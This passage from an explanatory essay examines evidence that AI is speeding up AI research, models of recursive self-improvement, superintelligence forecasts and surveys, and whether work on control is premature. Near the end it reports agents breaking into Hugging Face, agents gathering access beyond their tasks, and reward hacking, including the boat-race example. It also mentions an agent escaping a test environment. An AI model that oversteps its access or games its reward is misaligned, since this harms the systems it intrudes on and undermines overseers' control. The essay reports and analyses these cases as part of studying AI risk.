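Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report on the model of that name. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

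About 88% of DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Huxiu's Chinese article *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI completed 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of them went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The other 88.1% counted as needing a person. This standard is strict, because a programmer who asks for a feature and then requests two small corrections has already given three instructions, even if AI wrote every line. The figure shows that people still direct most of the work, but it doesn't measure how much of the work they do.

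In a November interview with the *Financial Times*, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps people design, train and debug the next model, which is much less than Anthropic means by it. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim this process runs on its own.

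Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with helping to speed up Google's launch schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But a company can release models more often without making faster progress, by dividing the same improvement among more of them. To account for this when testing whether AI progress had accelerated, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with estimated scores for the days between record-setting models.

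The October report and the November interview could both be right. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. AI could then be a major factor in DeepMind's gains even though the trend has stayed steady, because progress would have slowed without it. The interview is weaker evidence than the report, because an executive with new products to sell has an incentive to describe their development as a breakthrough.

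DeepMind's finding makes it risky to treat Anthropic's pace as typical of the whole industry. It doesn't refute METR's finding, though, because the companies may differ and each measured progress with its own index.

### When the loop accelerates

AI can speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion, in which each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Whether that happens depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

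Let *A* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. Let *E* be all the research effort that has gone into it so far, and suppose that *A* = *E*<sup>*r*</sup>. The number *r* measures the returns to research. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the total effort makes the software 2.3 times as good, while if *r* is 0.7, it makes it only 1.6 times as good. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed supply of computing power, so that the effort it puts in each month is proportional to *A*. Then:

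1. For *A* to double, *E* has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>.
2. Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new effort as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the AI puts in effort twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2, or 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>, times as long as the one before.

Each doubling takes the same time as the last if *r* is exactly 1, less time if *r* is above 1, and more if it is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good.

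| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 20 months | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.5 months | 1.7 years |

A small difference in *r* changes the result enormously, but even an accelerating loop can speed up only gradually at first. When *r* is 1.2, the second doubling is less than three weeks shorter than the first. If *r* stayed at 1.2, the software in the model would become infinitely good after about four and a half years. That is impossible, so *r* has to fall at some point. According to Huxiu's article, the easy discoveries will run out and progress will follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then slower. The software could still improve greatly before the curve flattens.

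Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's researchers estimated it from the history of particular kinds of software and got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. A 2025 analysis that Tom Davidson co-wrote for the research organisation Forethought used a middle value of about 1.2 for AI software as a whole, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both a loop that fades quickly and one that accelerates rapidly. It is wide because nobody has good records of how much effort went into past improvements, and because the history of a chess program may be a poor guide to language models.

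METR's findings only partly resolve this. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. After METR's assessment, Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than it had seemed, because a moderate improvement in the models brought a large increase in labour. The evidence for the other two changed less. Davidson now considers an accelerating loop more likely but still thinks it "could go either way", and is more confident that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research. AI could take over all of AI research and progress could still slow down afterwards, though people often treat the two claims as one.

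### Computing power and slow experiments

The main objection to a runaway loop is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests on large models take a lot of computing power and sometimes months. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that better methods have depended on ever more computing power for experiments, so suddenly adding many AI researchers without adding chips would achieve much less than one might expect from their number.

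Ramez Naam made a related argument in the 2010s, in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. Thousands of engineers at a company like Intel use the latest chips to design better ones. This is also a feedback loop, but it produced decades of steady progress rather than an explosion, because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. The comparison is fair, though people still did much of the thinking at Intel, and their number could not double every few months.

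Slow experiments could also explain how Anthropic's staff can feel 12 times faster while the company's pace only doubles. Suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI speeds up 12-fold, and the other half to waiting for models to train. The project would then take ½ + (½ ÷ 12), or about 54%, of its original time, making it 1.8 times as fast. Even if the work took no time at all, the pace would only double. This is Amdahl's law, which Huxiu's article also applies to AI research. The calculation overstates the problem somewhat, because researchers can work on other projects while they wait, or choose smaller and better experiments.

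The bottleneck weakens the feedback loop as well. If labour and computing power are equally important, as Cotra assumes, and the supply of chips is fixed, then doubling the quality of the software raises research effort only by √2, or 1.41. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>1/*r* − ½</sup> times as long as the last. With *r* at 1.2 that is 1.26, so the loop slows down, and *r* would have to be above 2 for it to accelerate. (This would be too pessimistic if the estimate of *r* already allowed for the shortage of chips.)

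The supply of chips keeps growing, which supports the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. But AI can't speed up that growth as easily as it can speed up programming, because companies must order chips long in advance and may need years to build data centres to house them.

A still stricter view holds that labour can't replace computing power at all, so extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Davidson thinks METR's result rules this out, because Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while its computing power grew no faster than before. That follows only if AI's labour caused most of the doubling. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, the result is weak evidence about bottlenecks. Davidson also accepts that computing power could become a bottleneck later, once labour is much more plentiful, and has always considered this the most plausible version of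 the objection.

It's hard to tell from older data whether research labour can substitute for computing power, because AI companies have usually added researchers and chips at the same time. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu compared four companies over about a decade. They found that labour could easily substitute for computing power in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for experiments on leading models getting bigger as the models do.

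Some methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers can't discover them in small, cheap experiments. Progress would then depend on how quickly companies can afford larger training runs, however clever the AI researchers are.

Huxiu's article adds that AI research lacks a dependable check on its results. Lean can confirm a proof, but nothing comparable confirms that a new network design is a real advance, and an AI system that grades itself on a substitute measure may learn to exploit that measure. Much of AI research is easier to check than this suggests, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's prediction error. But choosing which expensive experiment to run takes judgement, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. Researchers at Anthropic did report "signs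 of life", meaning early hints that it soon might.

According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is the most direct evidence against the objection, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Davidson also points out that AI could matter a great deal even if the loop does not accelerate. Fully automated AI research would still make progress two to three times as fast, so ten years of progress at the old pace would take three to five years.

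## Forecasts and surveys of when superintelligence will arrive

Forecasters estimate when superintelligence will arrive by extending a trend, simulating how AI might speed up AI research, or surveying many people and taking the median answer. Their dates range from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they are predicting different events.

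### Turning a trend into a date

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The calculation is short:

Time needed = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target ÷ present horizon)

Suppose the best horizon is 8 hours and the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The target is 250 times as long, which takes about eight doublings. Eight doublings take 29 months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling and 56 months at the older pace of seven months.

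Other assumptions matter too. Each row of this table changes one thing about the first:

| Assumption | Months to a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Start at 8 hours, double every 3.6 months | 29 |
| Double every 7 months | 56 |
| Start at 40 hours, about GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon | 20 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 21 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 41 |
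| Require 80% success, with the slope of the invented model described earlier | 36 |
| Require 99% success, with the same slope | 52 |

If the estimate of the present horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the forecast date moves by only about four months at the faster rate. The shape of the curve matters much more. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after three years, because infinitely many doublings fit into that time. If each takes 10% more, the horizon is still below a work-year by then. But after the first four doublings the two curves are only about four months apart, which is hard to detect with measurements this noisy.

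### Whether any task length amounts to superintelligence

A model with a 2,000-hour horizon would succeed about half the time at software projects that take a person a year, but that would not make it superintelligent. Even a horizon that long in every field would only show that AI can do what skilled people can do. METR measures a task by how long people need for it, so it cannot assign a length to a task that nobody can do.

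The measure may not work for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split up, while a team can usually divide a month-long project into parts. If all long projects could be divided this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might take two months. Still, the argument suggests that the important threshold could be tasks of a few weeks rather than a year.

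Forecasters have the same trouble with less ambitious milestones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to predict when AI will reach "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They say they don't know which time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite one would be enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that in April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one because a new Claude model impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he assumed, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

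### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. His group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts a series of milestones between present models and superintelligence:

- Automated Coder: AI can replace a leading company's software engineers.
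- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. This takes judgement about which experiments to run as well as the ability to code them.
- Top-expert-dominating AI: AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it can automate all white-collar work.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues sharply shortened their forecast. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

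They dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to research from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
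| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop, assuming that it accelerates | Sometime in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

Some of these dates could easily be too late, because several of the simpler methods leave out any further speed-up from automation. Staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make other dates too early. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data about one company, Anthropic. If METR has overestimated AI's effect there, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

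The February date is especially fragile. In August, even the group's most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now think this has happened. They get the February date by keeping only the model's futures that match, so it depends on rare outcomes from a model that had just failed badly. The date moved later when they also required AI's speedup in May to have been only 1.2-fold.

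A result this surprising might also mean the observation is wrong. Anyone who really put the chance of this acceleration at 4% beforehand would need evidence 24 times as likely if the acceleration is real as if it isn't, just to reach even odds. The full evidence METR saw may be that strong, but outsiders can't check the parts Anthropic redacted.

The forecast also assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. Since August, the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. But Lifland and colleagues also call for an industry-wide pause. If companies agreed to one and the predicted advances didn't happen in 2027, that would not show the forecast was wrong. The assumption is reasonable for a warning, but it makes the forecast harder to evaluate.

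Other researchers have drawn similar conclusions from METR's report. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year if the acceleration compounds. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. He gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

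### How far the forecast has moved

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates a great deal, in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028, according to co-author Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. The scenario used 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, which can come before the median when a forecast gives some weight to much later dates. Alexander's median was later still, and he suggested reading the story as an unusually fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

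In December 2025 the group replaced its model, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before. The main reason was that the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new forecast for superintelligence was 2034, according to Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Then the dates began to move earlier again. These are the medians for an Automated Coder:

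| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By November, both expected the harder milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. Within a year, they had lowered their estimate of AI's early effect on research and then concluded that they had badly underestimated it.

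Forecasters should revise their estimates as evidence arrives, and the April revision had specific causes. METR had published a new set of tasks and results for new models, which led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The size of the revisions is more worrying, because it suggests that the next surprise could also move the date by years. In August, Lifland put an 80% chance on an Automated Coder arriving between June 2027 and October 2070, a range so wide that his median of January 2030 is not very informative by itself.

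Other forecasters changed their dates at the same times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* found that among the people it tracked, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The author adds that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who expects to believe in an earlier date next month should believe in it now. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore a sign that people are reacting too slowly or following each other.

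The group's comparisons with its own scenario have changed just as abruptly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By November, AI's effect on research seemed to be five months ahead of the scenario. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the scenario reaches a 1.7-fold acceleration only around April 2027. These results don't quite contradict each other, because the August figure combined many predictions, while the November one concerns a single quantity that is unusually hard to measure.

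### People who expect it later

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. The two discuss their disagreement in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

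Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what AI researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data. Kokotajlo expects automated research to speed up greatly and overcome weaknesses such as slow learning from experience. Erdil accepts that this feedback loop is possible but thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that it would last long. He still expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

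The two men disagree less than "2027 against 2040" suggests. Their estimates of the chance that something enormous will happen within roughly two years differ by a factor of about two and a half, and they agree that either probability is high enough to require serious planning.

Larger panels tend to give later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Participants estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

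The median expert's forecast for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Both groups put the chance of that at 80%. The experts' quartiles were 2039 and 2065. Someone who held exactly the median expert views would therefore give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% by the late 2050s.

One of the survey's forecasts was nearly reached before the survey closed. The experts were asked how long a task the best model would be able to complete 80% of the time at the end of 2026, and their median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This is a reason to expect the experts to give earlier dates when they next answer. It doesn't refute a forecast for 2050, because they can underestimate progress on software tasks and still be right that some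 occupations will take decades to automate.

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary. The groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff and 5% of American workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

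AI company staff have seen more of what AI can do, which may make them better judges. Of those surveyed, 59% said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the adults who use AI at work. But they mostly write software and do research, where AI helps most, so they may expect other jobs to change as fast as their own. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to an AI company.

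### How the wording changes the date

The Anthropic survey didn't cover superintelligence, and a Nobel-level discovery is a much lower bar, since a system could make one and still be bad at most jobs. Three months after the survey, Claude did most of the work on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would surely have won a Nobel Prize if mathematics had one.

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. *The case for AGI by 2030*, a forum discussion, suggests that the respondents may not have thought very carefully, or that they had in mind jobs where people strongly prefer a human.

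Forecasts can also be confusing because human-level AI and superintelligence may arrive years apart. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge work and AI that clearly outthinks the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that it will take less than a year, 50% less than four years, and 75% less than ten. He could therefore give dates several years apart, depending on which milestone he was asked about. His second milestone is also slightly weaker than superintelligence, because he allows a different AI in each field.

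A survey question can also measure how respondents expect others to answer, rather than what they themselves believe about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked panellists what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, and reported the answers as if they were probabilities. If every panellist is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid progress", that doesn't mean there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report after readers complained, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

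### Who has been right so far

In recent years, people who expected rapid progress have mostly made better forecasts of AI's abilities. The most systematic evidence comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which grades predictions from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%.

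One unlikely event is weak evidence, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. But they probably had a common cause, the unexpected success of language models, so they count as fewer than four independent mistakes.

The same people were too *optimistic* about climate technology, so they weren't simply biased against new technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero, so we can't use that accuracy to determine who is right about the distant future.

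Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. This gives some support to extrapolating from trends, but many of the questions were about things that change slowly, and an intelligence explosion would by definition break the trend.

In 2021 Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of AI development up to 2026, which Williams says has held up surprisingly well. Cotra was too cautious despite working on the subject full-time. In January 2026 her median forecast for the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March, after METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought 24 hours was far too low and guessed more than 100.

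The year isn't over, but GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week is much longer than 24 hours and much shorter than 100 hours. If the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Astra's release in September, it would reach roughly 80 hours by the end of December. Cotra's January forecast was too low, and the correction may turn out to be too high.

Many other predictions gave dates that were too early. The economist Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers to match people by 2010, and later changed the date to 2040. Some forecasters expected AI to solve around 90% of a standard set of programming problems by the end of 2025, but the best score was about 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

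*AI 2027* has also been much less accurate about ordinary work than about tests. Naam compared the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success in the original scenario with the lengths OpenAI and Google measured on their employees' work. The scenario's tasks were 111 and 114 times as long. Differences in how people were timed and requests that were impossible to fulfil explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

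### Selected hits and the interests of forecasters

Both sides choose examples that support their view. Believers cite the olympiad and Kokotajlo's scenario, while sceptics cite Simon. Suppose 200 people had written five-year scenarios in 2021, and each had a 2% chance of looking as accurate as Kokotajlo's by luck. We would expect about four to do so, and those are the ones people would still be sharing. Kokotajlo's scenario is better evidence than this suggests, because it was detailed and he has kept publishing forecasts that others can check. But the 2022 tournament is stronger evidence, because the organisers recorded everyone's predictions in advance and graded all of them, including the bad ones.

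Forecasters may also gain from giving a particular answer. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic recently listed its shares on the stock market, and a company that seems close to automating research can attract investors. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. But a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, and announcing that it is near a dangerous threshold invites regulation.

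The AI Futures Project campaigns for an AI slowdown, and early dates make that campaign seem more urgent, though the group doesn't sell AI. Its members have also staked their reputations on a scenario called *AI 2027*. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they admit that they may have subconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Sceptics who have said for years that AI is overrated also have reputations to protect.

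Financial interest alone doesn't explain why some forecasters give earlier dates than others. Erdil works for Google and has a median forecast of 2040, while Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, expects superintelligence next year.

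## Whether it is too early to talk about control

Someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 or later may think there is plenty of time to work out how to control it. The best-known version of this view comes from Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in 2015. Asked about warnings from people like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, Ng replied that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, he said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

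His argument has three premises:

1. Superintelligence is very far off. Ng's guess was hundreds of years, or perhaps thousands.
2. Work on controlling it would achieve nothing yet, because nobody knows how to go about it.
3. The subject takes attention away from harms that AI will cause sooner. Ng named job losses, and Ng, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, added that leaders were already misallocating resources "to address a phantom".

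Only the second premise would be enough by itself to show that it is too early, since useless work is a waste however urgent the problem is. Even if the problem is distant, as the first premise says, work on it may need to start early if solving it takes long enough.

Whether it is too early also depends on what people want to do. In 2015 the question was mostly whether a small number of researchers should study control. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, sceptics kept saying that AI was nowhere near human level and that demanding a ban on AI research would be idiotic, and the people leading the work on AI risk agreed with both points. In 2026 the heads of AI companies are discussing limits on their whole industry, which would cost far more than a few research salaries. So 2015 could have been the right time for research but much too early for limits.

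### How far off it has to be

Ng's first premise was already doubtful in 2015. He admitted that nobody could predict the next breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with expecting centuries of delay. In a 2014 survey that Slate Star Codex cites, AI researchers on average gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, used to say it would take between five and five hundred years.

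The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, countered such confidence with a story from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from atoms, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The story is a little too neat, because Szilárd had only an idea at that point. Physicists discovered fission only at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. Many experts who called something impossible were right, but people rarely tell stories about them. Still, the example shows that a field's leading expert can be badly wrong about timing, and that people may get closer to a decade's notice than a century's.

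Russell also objected to the comparison with Mars. Overpopulation there would be a side effect of settling the planet, which hardly anyone is working on yet, while companies are spending enormous sums to build human-level AI on purpose. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed a closer analogy, a project to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe or drink there.

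In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky doubted that people would get a clear warning before AGI arrived. He described an experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but people sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. A fire alarm helps because everybody hears it and nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected no equivalent for AGI and thought experts would keep disagreeing until the end. Even the inventors, he thought, might misjudge how close they were. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

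Events have partly contradicted Yudkowsky. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Amodei gave it as one of two reasons to slow down. But Yudkowsky was right that people wouldn't agree on what such a warning meant.

### A worked example of lead time

Suppose it takes ten years to work out how to control a superintelligence, and there is a 20% chance that one arrives within ten years. If the chance is the same each year, about 2.2%, it takes 31 years to reach even odds. Someone whose best guess is three decades away might therefore feel safe waiting ten years before starting. But there is a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives during the wait, before the work has even begun. The chance that it arrives before the work is finished is higher:

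1 − 0.8<sup>(years of waiting + 10) / 10</sup>

| When the work starts | Chance that superintelligence arrives before it is finished |
|---|---|
| Now | 20% |
| In 5 years | 28% |
| In 10 years | 36% |
| In 20 years | 49% |

If it takes ten years to work out how to control superintelligence, waiting for a warning sign is safe only if the sign comes at least ten years before superintelligence does. If the sign comes only three years before, the work will be finished seven years too late, no matter when superintelligence arrives.

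The example depends on the 20% figure. If the chance of arrival within ten years were 0.1%, which is closer to Ng's view, waiting ten years would raise the chance of being late from 0.1% to 0.2%, and he would have been right to work on something else. Few forecasters would now accept such a low figure. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose forecasts are among the later ones, gave answers that imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Williams, who is sceptical about imminent superintelligence, thinks sceptics must allow for being wrong and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

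In the example, a year of work now is also worth as much as a year of work later, which contradicts Ng's second premise. If early work is only a tenth as useful, ten years of it replace one later year, so starting early gains very little.

### Whether early work paid off

David McAllester, a computer scientist who took the risks of AI seriously, gave a reason to expect later work to be more useful. According to Slate Star Codex, he thought the first general AI systems would be too unintelligent to be dangerous and would make an excellent test bed. Amodei makes a similar argument in his September essay about 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. He writes that slowing down made little sense then, because the models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying those models to learn about the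 risks of later ones to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, but he calls present models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

But some early work did pay off. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train agents to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. The method works like this:

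1. The agent tries various movements, and a person watches two short clips of them.
2. The person picks the clip that looks more like the intended behaviour.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If clips A and B score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)). A lead of two points means a chance of 88%.
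4. The agent learns by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model, while the person goes on comparing clips.

Teaching the backflip took about 900 comparisons, which a person could make in less than an hour. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. In its 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

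This alignment research was clearly ready before developers needed it. It's less clear how much difference the early start made, because a company that wanted to sell a chatbot would have had good commercial reasons to invent something similar. The method also has a weakness that matters more as models improve. People can only reward what looks good to them, and the agent learns to score well on the reward model, which only approximates their judgement.

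Early theoretical work has found much less use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to work out the mathematics of a safe, highly intelligent agent before anyone could build one. In 2015, its researchers and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an agent accept being switched off, without trying to prevent it or bring it about. None of their proposals met all their requirements. In 2020, the institute said that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is good by the standards of its original goal. Nobody knows how to prove anything like that about a large neural network. Developers use almost none of these ideas today, but such ideas could still become practical because AI is now very good at writing formal proofs.

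Early researchers predicted problems better than they solved them. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same means to those goals, such as resources. In the July incident, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might be useful to the group. In 2016 OpenAI published an example of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend. A program that was supposed to win a boat race kept circling to collect points and never finished the course. Ten years later, the company named reward hacking as a primary cause of the break-in.

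So Ng's second premise was roughly right about much of the theory but wrong about experiments on systems that already existed. The boat race also suggests that the work may take more than ten years, since researchers had a simple example of the problem a decade ago and still have not solved it.

### Whether it distracts from present harms

Other critics of talk about superintelligence focus mainly on Ng's third premise. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied to the 2023 open letter that the real harms of AI come from what companies are doing now, and listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power. On this view, attention to imaginary machines helps the people responsible for existing ones avoid blame. Such critics also describe harms to individuals. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft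 he had not committed, after a face recognition program wrongly matched his photo.

This would be a strong objection if worrying about one kind of harm made people worry less about the other, but the direct evidence suggests that it mostly doesn't. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich (2025) ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to human existence made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other immediate harms, which still concerned them more. However, the experiments measured opinions, and policymakers also have limited time. A parliament can debate only so many AI bills, and a minister who meets the head of an AI company about superintelligence may not have time for a meeting about face recognition.

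Some measures, such as rules requiring outside testing and incident reporting, would help with both a biased hiring program and an agent that escapes its test environment. The conflict is sharper over policies that make sense only if superintelligence is coming.

### AI as normal technology

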